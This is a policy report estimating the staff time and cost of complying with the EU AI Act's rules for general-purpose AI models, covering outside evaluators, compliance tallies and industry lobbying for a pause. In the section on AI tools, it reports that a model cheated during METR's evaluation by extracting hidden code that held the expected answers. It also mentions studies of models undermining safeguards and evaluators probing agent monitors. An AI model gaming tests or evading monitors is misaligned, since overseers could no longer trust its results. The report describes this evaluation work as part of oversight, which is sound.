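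**Unredacted reports to a regulator.** The Code requires a full report on every upper-tier model, whatever the results, which is new for nearly all developers. Before the Code, companies mainly promised to contact governments when a model crossed a threshold. Google undertook to share relevant information with authorities if that happened, Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection, and Z.ai had a policy of notifying a regulator. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone. Writing the report adds little work, because a company would produce the unredacted version first anyway. Much of the extra cost is likely to come from lawyers, who will read a document for a regulator more carefully than an internal one.

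**Access for outside evaluators.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used outside testers before the Code required it, but truly independent testing is much rarer. The Future of Life Institute found that developers often paid the testers, and that few companies disclosed how free the testers were to publish. OpenAI's outside testing finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Some companies therefore already had outsiders test their models before release, but giving evaluators free access after release, with a right to publish, is new for nearly all.

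Putting these together with the framework comparisons gives a rough sorting for mid-2026:

| Already common among leading developers | Done by some | New for nearly all |
|---|---|---|
| A written safety framework | A named executive for risk | Dated forecasts of future capability |
| Capability tiers for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Audit and board oversight | Estimates of how likely harm is |
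| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Written reasons for accepting a risk | A full report to a regulator on every model |
| Refusal training and filters | Outside testing before release | Free access for outside evaluators after release |
| A public system card | Tiers or tests for manipulation | A set process for finding unknown kinds of risk |

It is hard to tell how much of the required security work companies had already done, because they disclose little about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had done the least on protecting model weights. If that is still true, security could be one of the largest additions to their work, though a comparison of documents would barely show it.

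For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the first two columns cover most of the testing and much of the writing. Their added burden is mainly in the third column, in security, and in bringing existing work up to a higher standard. For a developer without a framework, such as DeepSeek or perhaps Mistral, most of the table may be new. Such a company may still have relevant staff. Z.ai, which had no public framework, told the Future of Life Institute that it had 20 to 30 technical people on its safety teams.

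The amount of new work could also change if expectations rise. Human uplift studies, for example, would be new work for every company in the 2026 index, since none ran one on its flagship model.

### How much a template can save

Much of the drafting is standard, as METR's free template shows. Its November 2025 version has ready text on testing, outside evaluators, staff responsibilities, incident response, record-keeping and updates. A key marks which text derives from the Code, which derives from California's law, and which METR added. METR published an earlier version, based on the Code's third draft, in English, French and Chinese.

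Much of what METR leaves open needs technical judgement. A company has to justify when it runs its quick tests, and METR invites it to replace the suggested tiers with its own. The August 2025 version has a bracketed note in place of a manipulation tier, but it does offer a measurable tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

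A developer that starts from the template could probably have a complete draft in days. But building the tests that measure the cyber tier takes far longer than copying the tier from the template. In the August version, one suggested safeguard against biological misuse is to check that attackers cannot find a general way around the model's defences in thousands of hours of attempts.

Copying METR's template is not enough for compliance, because the Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework and METR says it does not believe its template is state of the art or reduces risks to an acceptable level.

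### Similar laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have also passed laws requiring these documents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a framework covering risk thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and how they review risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois goes further than the Code by requiring an independent audit every year. The EU is stricter about what the regulator receives, since the AI Office gets full reports and not just published summaries.

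This overlap makes it hard to say how much work the EU's rules add. If the EU repealed them, a large American developer would still have to write a framework for California, so on a strict count the EU adds little of that work. By the same reasoning, California adds little as long as the EU keeps its rules, even though together the laws require a document that some companies would not otherwise write. The fair approach is to attribute the shared work to the laws jointly and to the EU alone only what the states do not require, such as the manipulation analysis and the unredacted Model Report. For a European developer too small for the American laws to cover, all of the work counts toward the EU's burden.

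### Whether a practice costs more once it is mandatory

All these comparisons leave existing practices out of the compliance burden. A company could reasonably object to that, because it can drop, shorten or postpone a voluntary practice. Once the law requires the practice, the company loses that choice and must also be able to prove what it did.

Suppose a company has spent two years testing every model for biological risk, usually for four weeks each. It now wants to cut the next round to one week because a competitor is about to release a rival product. The company's own policy allows this, but the Act may require all four weeks. If so, the other three weeks are an added burden, even though someone comparing documents would have counted the testing as something the company already did.

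Companies use this freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

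Defenders of the law usually reply that its purpose is to hold companies to their promises. On this view, it adds costs only for companies that would have broken those promises, and the costs are for safety work they had told the public they would do. The Code also leaves companies some room to adapt, since they set their own risk criteria and can revise their Frameworks if they explain the changes. The European Commission argues that following the Code takes less administrative work than demonstrating compliance another way.

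This is a good argument that the burden is justified, but some burden remains. Keeping evidence for ten years and having lawyers check each report takes time, even at a company that never cuts a test short. Companies also lose the freedom to drop a practice. That loss is harder to measure, and it grows if competitors outside the rules are dropping theirs. Estimates of the added burden based on lists of existing practices are therefore low, and they will become less reliable as voluntary standards slip.

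## Staff time and money spent on safety evaluations

A company might have two people or twenty testing its models for biological risk. Comparing its documents with the Code doesn't show how many, so estimating the burden requires records of staff time, money and access. Outside evaluators publish some of the most useful records, because they often explain the conditions they worked under. Developers' own staff time is harder to measure, and any estimate of it relies partly on assumptions.

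### Weeks of access and numbers of testers

In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute listed the longest continuous access that three developers gave any outside evaluator before release:

| Model | Longest access before release | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | 9 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | None |

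OpenAI's two to three weeks for evaluations is shorter than the Code's example of at least four weeks, but an experienced evaluator can prepare its tests before receiving the model.

These figures also don't measure how much work the testers did. The nine organisations that tested GPT-5 would have spent about 12 person-months in total if each had two people on it for three weeks, but about two if each had one person on it for one week. Headcounts also leave out how long each person worked. The 11 biology and chemistry experts who tested Claude Opus 4.7 would have spent 2.5 person-months in total if each worked for a week, and 11 if each worked for a month.

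Testers repeat many tests because a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity evaluations and 50 in its tests for deception, according to the Future of Life Institute. For machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, each set totaling about 32 hours. Tests can run in parallel, mostly unsupervised, so extra attempts require more computing power rather than much more staff time.

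Comparing models with people requires human working time. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take humans. Most of its original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2025) noted in a progress report, and frontier models could already complete many of them. Harder tasks take people longer. If three people each try 20 new tasks at eight hours a task, the work takes 480 hours, or three person-months. At 40 hours a task, it takes 15 person-months. The evaluator can reuse the results for later models, which spreads the cost over several releases.

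A human uplift study also requires recruiting participants. If 40 people each spent two days on a task, half of them with the model's help, their work would total about four person-months, not counting the time needed to plan the study and grade the answers.

### What an outside review takes

The best record of an evaluator's staff time comes from METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for just over 11 weeks. That is a little over six person-months. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

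All this effort went into studying only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and a shorter review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR took no payment, and Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

Smaller reviews take much less staff time. According to METR's list of its work, one employee spent three weeks (about 0.7 of a person-month) looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

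The developer also has to put in time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided:

- the final model and a version without the usual safeguards
- the model's unedited chain of thought
- a guide to setting up its coding software for outside testers
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages for a review of its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

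Reviews can also overlap with revisions. METR reviewed an 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March, and published the results on 12 March (METR, 2026). This took about a month, but it did not necessarily delay the model's release, because the report was not a condition for release.

A company-wide review can spread the evaluation effort over several models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Neal & Leroy, a firm that advised METR on the project, puts the public report at over 300 pages. METR thanked company staff for "substantial effort", but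 that description is hard to convert into hours. Any company could have dropped out without public notice, so the work was voluntary rather than required by the EU.

### Assessors working inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside assessors into their offices. The main reason, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks can arise during training or while the company uses the model internally.

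Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) attributes the arrangement to the company's own public commitment and mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The update also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

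OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four partners. Their work differs a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject | Known staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no team size given |
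| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a second test of its monitoring | None given |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None given |

Apollo's team could put in up to 24 person-months, about four times METR's effort at Anthropic. The true figure may be lower, because named assessors don't necessarily work full-time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, although six METR employees had access by mid-October.

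The terms create work for OpenAI too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI vets the assessors, provides devices and workspace, pays for computing power, decides on each request for more access, and reads the report before publication to ask for redactions. Disputes can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's agreement adds the task of confirming information from employees, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

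OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Full access would therefore probably demand more of OpenAI's staff than the pilot does.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports the largest sum. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $200 million a year each if spread evenly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work but would prefer pooled or government funding. The $1 billion is a planned investment in capacity that Anthropic presents as part of its own commitment,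 so it should not be counted as a cost of EU law.

The arrangements are still relevant to the Act, because a company can use the same assessment to meet several commitments if the assessor is independent enough for the Code. But the Code requires outside testing of each risk and some free access after release, not a permanent on-site team. The embedded projects therefore belong near the upper end of any estimate of what the Code requires.

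### A tally for one frontier release

The totals below are this report's own estimates, based on these records and on assumptions. No company or regulator has endorsed them. They are for a developer with 2,000 employees that already has a Framework and releases two new flagship models a year, so the total for each release includes half a year of company-wide work. One person-month is 160 hours, or about 21 working days.

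| Task | Gross person-months | Of which added | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, training summary and copyright work | 1–4 | 1–3 | Assumed: about 15 pages of documents, some data analysis, and half a year of complaints |
| Notification and Framework | 1–4 | 1–2 | Assumed: half of a yearly review, including forecasts |
| Identifying and analysing risks | 2–8 | 1–4 | Assumed: half a person-month to two for each of the four specified risks |
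| The developer's own tests | 8–48 | 2–12 | For each risk, from two people for the Code's four weeks to six people for two months |
| Testing safeguards | 2–12 | 0–3 | Roughly 300 to 1,900 hours of attempts to get around them; assumed |
| Helping outside evaluators | 1–8 | 0–4 | From one light review to four that take two person-months each |
| Model Report | 2–9 | 1–5 | 186 pages, at a quarter of a day to a full day per page |
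| Responsibilities, monitoring, incidents and records | 2–12 | 1–6 | Assumed: a third of a person to two people for six months |
| Security | 6–60 | 0–30 | Assumed: one to ten engineers for six months |
| **Total** | **25–165** | **7–69** | |

The page count for the Model Report, 186 pages, is the length of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as given in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic writes these reports under its own policy and they cover more than one model, so 186 pages is a high estimate for a Model Report.

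The low figure for staff time spent helping outside evaluators comes from METR's reviews. Answering two dozen questions at four hours each takes 96 hours, and 15 interviews at two hours each, including preparation, take 30, for a total of about 0.8 person-months. The high figure also includes time for engineers to fix technical problems and lawyers to check for confidential material.

Of the developer's own tests, only those for manipulation count as added, because the leading companies were already testing for the other three risks. The other added figures assume that the company would have done about half of the analysis, reporting and monitoring anyway, along with somewhat less than half of the paperwork and most of the work on safeguards.

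At a company of 2,000 people, two such releases would take a total of 0.2% to 1.4% of a year's staff time. The added work would account for 0.06% to 0.6%. Even the high figure is small for the whole company, but the work would fall heavily on a few teams. A company with 30 specialists in dangerous-capability testing would notice losing 12 person-months of their time to compliance.

The tally leaves out the engineering needed to build new safeguards, computing power, human uplift studies, any income lost to a delay, and the evaluators' own time. Four outside reviews on the scale of METR's work at Anthropic would take about 25 person-months. They would cost about $1.65 million at The Future Society's assumed fee of $3,000 a day, although METR and Transluce have worked unpaid.

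### The same tally for a smaller European provider

If a European company of 50 people releases one model a year, has just crossed the 10^25 threshold, and has never written a Framework, all of its company-wide work for that year counts toward the one release.

| Task | Gross person-months | Of which added | What differs from the large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, training summary and copyright work | 1–5 | 1–4 | It has fewer old documents to reuse |
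| Notification and Framework | 1–4 | 1–4 | It starts from METR's free template |
| Identifying and analysing risks | 1–6 | 1–6 | One small team covers all four risks |
| The developer's own tests | 4–16 | 3–12 | For each risk, from one person for a month to two people for two months |
| Testing safeguards | 1–6 | 1–5 | It has fewer products to check |
| Helping outside evaluators | 1–4 | 1–4 | The reviews are shorter |
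| Model Report | 1–4 | 1–4 | The Code lets small companies give less detail |
| Responsibilities, monitoring, incidents and records | 2–6 | 2–6 | A sixth of a person to half a person for a year |
| Security | 3–24 | 2–18 | A quarter of an engineer to two engineers for a year |
| **Total** | **15–75** | **13–63** | |

All the staffing figures here are assumptions. They allow for the small company doing less evaluation work than a large one, since its model is probably less capable and has fewer users, but the AI Office might not accept as little work as the lowest figures imply.

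The small company's gross burden is lower than the large developer's, but its added burden is about the same because it had done little of the work before. That added burden of 13 to 63 person-months is a much larger share of the small company's staff time, at 2% to 11% of a year's work for 50 people. At the high end, more than five people would spend the whole year on work the company would not otherwise have done.

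If a company has a suitable reference model, the Code's reduced requirements for "similarly safe" models could save it most of the 5 to 20 person-months needed for its own tests and outside evaluation.

### The assumptions that matter most

The large developer's gross total depends most on the security estimate. Assuming ten security engineers instead of one adds 54 person-months, while assuming the largest testing teams instead of the smallest adds 40. No other task adds more than 10. The security range is also the least reliable, because no recorded figure supports it. Without security, the totals would be 19 to 105 person-months gross and 7 to 39 added.

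The range for testing is slightly better supported. METR's six person-months and Apollo's 24 each covered a single subject, and the tally's high case allows 12 per risk. If every risk needed as much work as Apollo's project, testing would take 96 person-months and the gross total would reach 213. That seems too high for the Code's purposes, since Apollo is examining training and internal use over four months, not just whether one model is ready for release.

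The added burden depends heavily on what the company would have done without the law. The tally assumes that it would have kept testing for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. If it would have stopped all of those tests, the added burden rises from 7–69 person-months to 13–105. This is an extreme case, because companies also test to protect their customers and reputations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, justifies outside assessments as a way to check its safety claims and find blind spots. If the company would only have shortened its tests, the added burden falls somewhere in between.

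The Future Society's forecast of 17 to 35 extra person-months for evaluation is relatively high. The equivalent items in the frontier tally (the company's own tests, testing safeguards and helping outsiders) add 2 to 19 person-months. The two estimates would be closer if the company had previously done less testing.

### Whether AI tools reduce the work

AI tools are already part of evaluation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), the method improved OpenAI's risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. These results are evidence that testing improved, but they don't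 show that it needed fewer staff.

If AI halved the time spent drafting documentation, the Framework and the Model Report, the frontier developer would save only 2 to 8.5 person-months out of a total of 25 to 165. Halving the time spent on its own tests would save 4 to 24 person-months.

More capable models can also be harder to test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR did not trust either number. Evaluators have to find the cheating, decide how to score it and build tasks that are harder to exploit.

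Faster progress could also use up the savings from AI tools. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI tools halve the work per model but a company releases twice as many flagship models, its evaluators have as much work as before.

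## The industry campaign to pause the Act

In the summer of 2025, companies, trade associations and several governments were asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. Almost none of them gave a solid figure for the compliance burden, though one would have helped their case and developers know their own costs better than any outsider. Their statements still show which rules companies objected to, once complaints about high-risk AI systems are set aside.

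### The July 2025 letter

In early July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three of her colleagues. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 signatories at the time, and the Initiative's website now lists 58.

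Most of the signatories use AI or build products on it. They include Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, along with many start-ups and a few business associations. The clearest exceptions are Mistral and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, which both train their own large models. None of the big American developers signed.

The signatories wanted the Commission to propose a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models would then have started in August 2027. The Act already gave providers until then to bring older models into compliance, so the pause would mainly have helped companies releasing new ones.

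Their main reasons for seeking a pause were that EU rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex", that the guidelines and standards were not ready, and that Europe risked falling behind in developing and using AI. They said they had "detailed proposals" for simplification, and they did not dispute the Act's basic aims.

The letter contains no estimate of cost, staff time or delayed releases. The only large numbers on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website describe its supporters, who represent more than 110 organisations, over $3 trillion in market value and 3.7 million jobs. Politicians paid attention because of the supporters' size, but these figures don't measure compliance work, such as the time it takes to write a Model Report.

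The signatories could hardly have estimated the cost of the model duties, because the final Code came out about a week after the letter. The letter's lack of a cost figure is therefore weak evidence that the cost was low, but it also means that nobody can cite the letter as evidence that the cost was high.

Mistral's signature on the letter is the most informative, because Mistral would have to do the compliance work itself and probably belongs to the upper tier. Mistral signed the Code soon after publication, which fits the complaint in the letter that the Code was still missing and suggests that Mistral found the text acceptable. Signing the Code doesn't show that Mistral found the work light, since it is also the easiest way to demonstrate compliance.

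### Trade associations and governments

CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had called for a pause a week earlier. CCIA Europe singled out the rules for general-purpose models, which it said still lacked essential guidance weeks before they applied. The only figure it gave was the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030, which it said a rushed rollout could jeopardise. It did not estimate how much of that gain would be lost because of the Act, so the figure does not measure the Act's cost.

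Dozens of start-ups, including Synthesia, Lovable and Voi, had asked for a pause in enforcement a few days before the larger companies did, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025).

Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on 6 June, went further, saying the Act's compliance demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses". The duties for general-purpose models had not started yet, so any cost to their developers must have come from preparing early or from the few parts of the Act that had applied since February, such as its bans on certain uses of AI.

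Several governments also wanted more time:

- Poland, which then chaired the meetings of EU ministers, proposed a mechanism in early June for postponing parts of the Act. The Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.
- Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to longer deadlines because the technical standards were late, as Table.Media (2025) reported.
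- Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules "confusing", according to a news report on KFGO.
- Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, was still defending a pause in October. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* gives her reason as the delay in standards for high-risk systems.

The German and Danish arguments have little to do with general-purpose models. Companies with high-risk systems were waiting for harmonised standards, but the Commission had not requested any for models and was relying on the Code.

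### The Commission's refusal

On 4 July 2025, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He said in the Commission's briefing that this was because the law itself sets the deadlines.

The Commission refused on legal grounds. It cannot suspend a law that the Parliament and the Council have adopted, and can only propose an amendment, which takes months. Its refusal is therefore not evidence that it had looked at companies' costs and found them reasonable.

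The Commission also kept the option of a narrower delay. In June, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not rule out postponing certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. For models, she promised to publish the Code before the August deadline, Verdict reported. In September, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), the Commission official Yvo Volman told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table, which left room for a partial one.

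### Opposition to a pause

Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission not to yield to industry pressure. The *Open Letter* from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, describes an appeal in which AI experts asked von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the Code. ALLAI's head, Catelijne Muller, rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation. She argued that AI had always been subject to law, since safety and anti-discrimination rules applied to it long before the Act.

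If Muller is right, other laws already required some of the work that companies blame on the Act. This point is reasonable for discrimination and copyright, but not for the Framework, the Model Report or the public training summary, which no earlier EU law required.

It is hard to find a company that publicly opposed a pause. A developer that had already prepared for the rules would have had some reason to oppose one, because a delay would help slower competitors, but it would also have benefited from the extra time. Neither side in the public debate offered measurements of the compliance burden.

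### Which arguments apply to general-purpose models

Model developers had good reason to complain about missing guidance in the summer of 2025. The Code was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began, and the Commission's guidelines followed with 15 days left. Three weeks is not enough to write a first Framework, find outside evaluators and trace millions of web addresses in old training data.

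However, developers then had a year before the AI Office could fine anyone. Companies with high-risk systems faced a worse problem. Their duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies planned to finish the relevant standards only in the last quarter of that year, according to Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). These companies would have had to comply before they knew which ways of complying would be accepted. By 2026, the argument was much weaker for models, although some details, such as who counts as a qualified outside evaluator, were still undecided that autumn.

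The campaign offered little evidence of direct cost for either group. Meta, for instance, complained of "disproportionate compliance burdens" in December 2025 but gave no figure in hours or euros. The model duties had by then applied for four months, so a company could at least have reported its spending to date.

The AI Act's overlap with other laws partly concerns general-purpose models. Facebook Germany, Meta's German subsidiary, told the German government that it wanted the Act to fit better with the EU's copyright directive and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). A model developer has to deal with copyright under both copyright law and the AI Act, but the policy it writes for the AI Act largely describes how it already handles copyright. The overlap is heavier for manufacturers,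 because a machine with built-in AI can come under both the AI Act and a separate product safety law with its own tests and paperwork.

Competitiveness is the broadest of these arguments and the hardest to test. The model rules apply to every provider that sells in the EU, so American and Chinese developers face the same duties there as European ones. European developers are at a disadvantage because most are small, and the same work takes up a larger share of their staff time. That is a good argument for lighter duties for small providers, but a two-year pause would have given the same relief to large providers such as Google.

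Postponing only the duties for general-purpose models could have made compliance harder for companies like Airbus and BNP Paribas. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model needs the developer's documentation for its own compliance, and it would have had to wait for those documents. This may be why the signatories wanted the duties for models and for high-risk systems postponed together, though they did not say so.

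### What company surveys measured

The survey that critics of the Act cited most in mid-2025 came from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which commissioned it from the research firm Strand Partners. AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025) gives three results:

- 68% of the European businesses surveyed struggled to understand their responsibilities under the AI Act.
- Businesses estimated that about 40% of their IT spending went towards compliance-related costs.
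- Businesses that were uncertain about regulation planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year.

The 68% figure concerns companies' understanding of the law. A company can be confused about rules that don't apply to it, and most businesses that use a chatbot or translation tool have few duties under the Act.

The 40% figure covers compliance of every kind, not just with the AI Act, and for an IT department that includes data protection and cybersecurity. Most of the Act did not yet apply when businesses answered. The 28% figure describes plans, and businesses that are unsure about regulation may also be smaller or already less interested in AI.

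More importantly, the survey covers businesses in general. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* puts the 2026 edition's sample at 17,000 businesses across Europe. If there are around 50 providers of general-purpose models and all of them took part, they would make up only 0.3% of that sample. The same edition found that 54% of businesses used AI, up from 33% two years earlier, although advanced uses had barely grown. The Act has not stopped adoption, but the survey cannot show whether adoption would have been faster without it.

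Amazon also has an interest in the result, because it develops models and belongs to CCIA. A sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which results to promote, though that doesn't make the answers wrong. The June 2025 news report on KFGO was largely about missing guidance for general-purpose models, so a reader could easily have taken the 68% it cited for a finding about model developers.

There seems to be no public survey of the providers themselves. There are only a few dozen, so the AI Office or a trade association could ask each one how many person-months compliance took.

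### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The campaign got part of what it wanted. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay for high-risk uses of AI such as job applications, exams and credit checks. It told member states that the delay was mainly because late standards caused legal uncertainty and the late appointment of national authorities made it harder for companies to prepare. Model developers, by contrast, already had the Code and a working supervisor, the AI Office.

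The Commission wanted high-risk duties to start on new dates, six or twelve months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, with a final deadline if they were not. The Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, and the final text has fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Delay |
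|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes one change that does affect model developers, an expanded enforcement role for the AI Office. Under the Commission's proposal, the Office would supervise AI systems as well as models when the same company makes both. This should save some work for a company like Google, which would otherwise deal with national authorities about its products and with the AI Office about the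 models inside them. Even Meta, which wanted the whole Act paused, supported this change because it expected one supervisor to be more consistent than many.

Observers disagree about why the Commission changed its mind. *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, points to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* argues that the Commission adopted key messages from Google, Microsoft and Meta. It also reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, but that total covers all digital laws, including privacy and platform rules, so it does not measure spending against the AI Act alone.

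Lobbying probably helped, but it doesn't explain the result very well on its own. The companies with the largest lobbying budgets develop general-purpose models, yet the EU left the model rules alone. The state of the guidance explains more of the difference. It also mattered that the model duties had already begun, since postponing a rule is politically easier than withdrawing one.

Most reactions to the Omnibus came from people concerned with high-risk systems. Banks, which use AI to judge whether customers can repay loans, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them.

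### The model rules companies most wanted to change

Lobbying documents are most useful for the specific changes companies request in them. A company can easily call a whole law burdensome, but it has limited time with officials and is likely to use that time on the rules it minds most.

CCIA objected that the Omnibus did not raise the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk and did not fix wording that extends the Act's copyright provisions beyond the EU (Euronews, 2025). A higher threshold would not reduce the work for companies that remained in the upper tier. In May 2026, CCIA Europe (2026) called the high-risk delay "the bare minimum" and regretted that lawmakers had not added a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content. The labelling rules concern AI systems and are separate from the duties in Articles 53 and 55, though many model developers have to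 follow both.

Meta made the most direct proposal, an amendment under which Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine model providers, would apply only from August 2028. It argued that lawmakers could legally add this to the Omnibus because they were already changing the article that contains the Act's dates. The amendment would have kept the August 2025 start date for the duties and delayed only the fines. It would therefore have saved no work for a provider that intended to comply in full, and the benefit would have gone to companies that were unsure whether they complied or had decided not to.

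Meta's main argument was that the EU should regulate risky uses of AI, not the development of models. This is an objection to having model rules at all, so it would apply even if compliance were easy. Meta also opposed extending lighter penalties from small companies to somewhat larger ones, arguing that risk depends on the system rather than the size of its developer.

The Bundestag lobby register shows that Facebook Germany also asked the German economy ministry in September 2025 for revisions to the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the transparency templates. In March 2026 Facebook Germany sent the digital ministry a two-page Meta paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity* (2026). The paper again asked for a pause of the whole Act, including the model rules, until at least August 2028 to allow a review focused on competitiveness.

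The requests concern who falls into the upper tier, how far the copyright rules reach, when fines begin, and the content of the official guidance. The July 2025 letter, CCIA's June statement and Meta's two papers do not single out safety testing or the Model Documentation Form as too much work. Companies may still find those tasks expensive, but if evaluation were the Act's main cost, at least one of these documents would probably include a request to reduce it.

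German law requires companies to report their lobbying effort in the lobby register. Facebook Germany reported spending about €1.45 million and the equivalent of 1.55 full-time staff on lobbying in 2025, on all subjects. No similar rule requires developers to report the staff time they spend complying with the AI Act.

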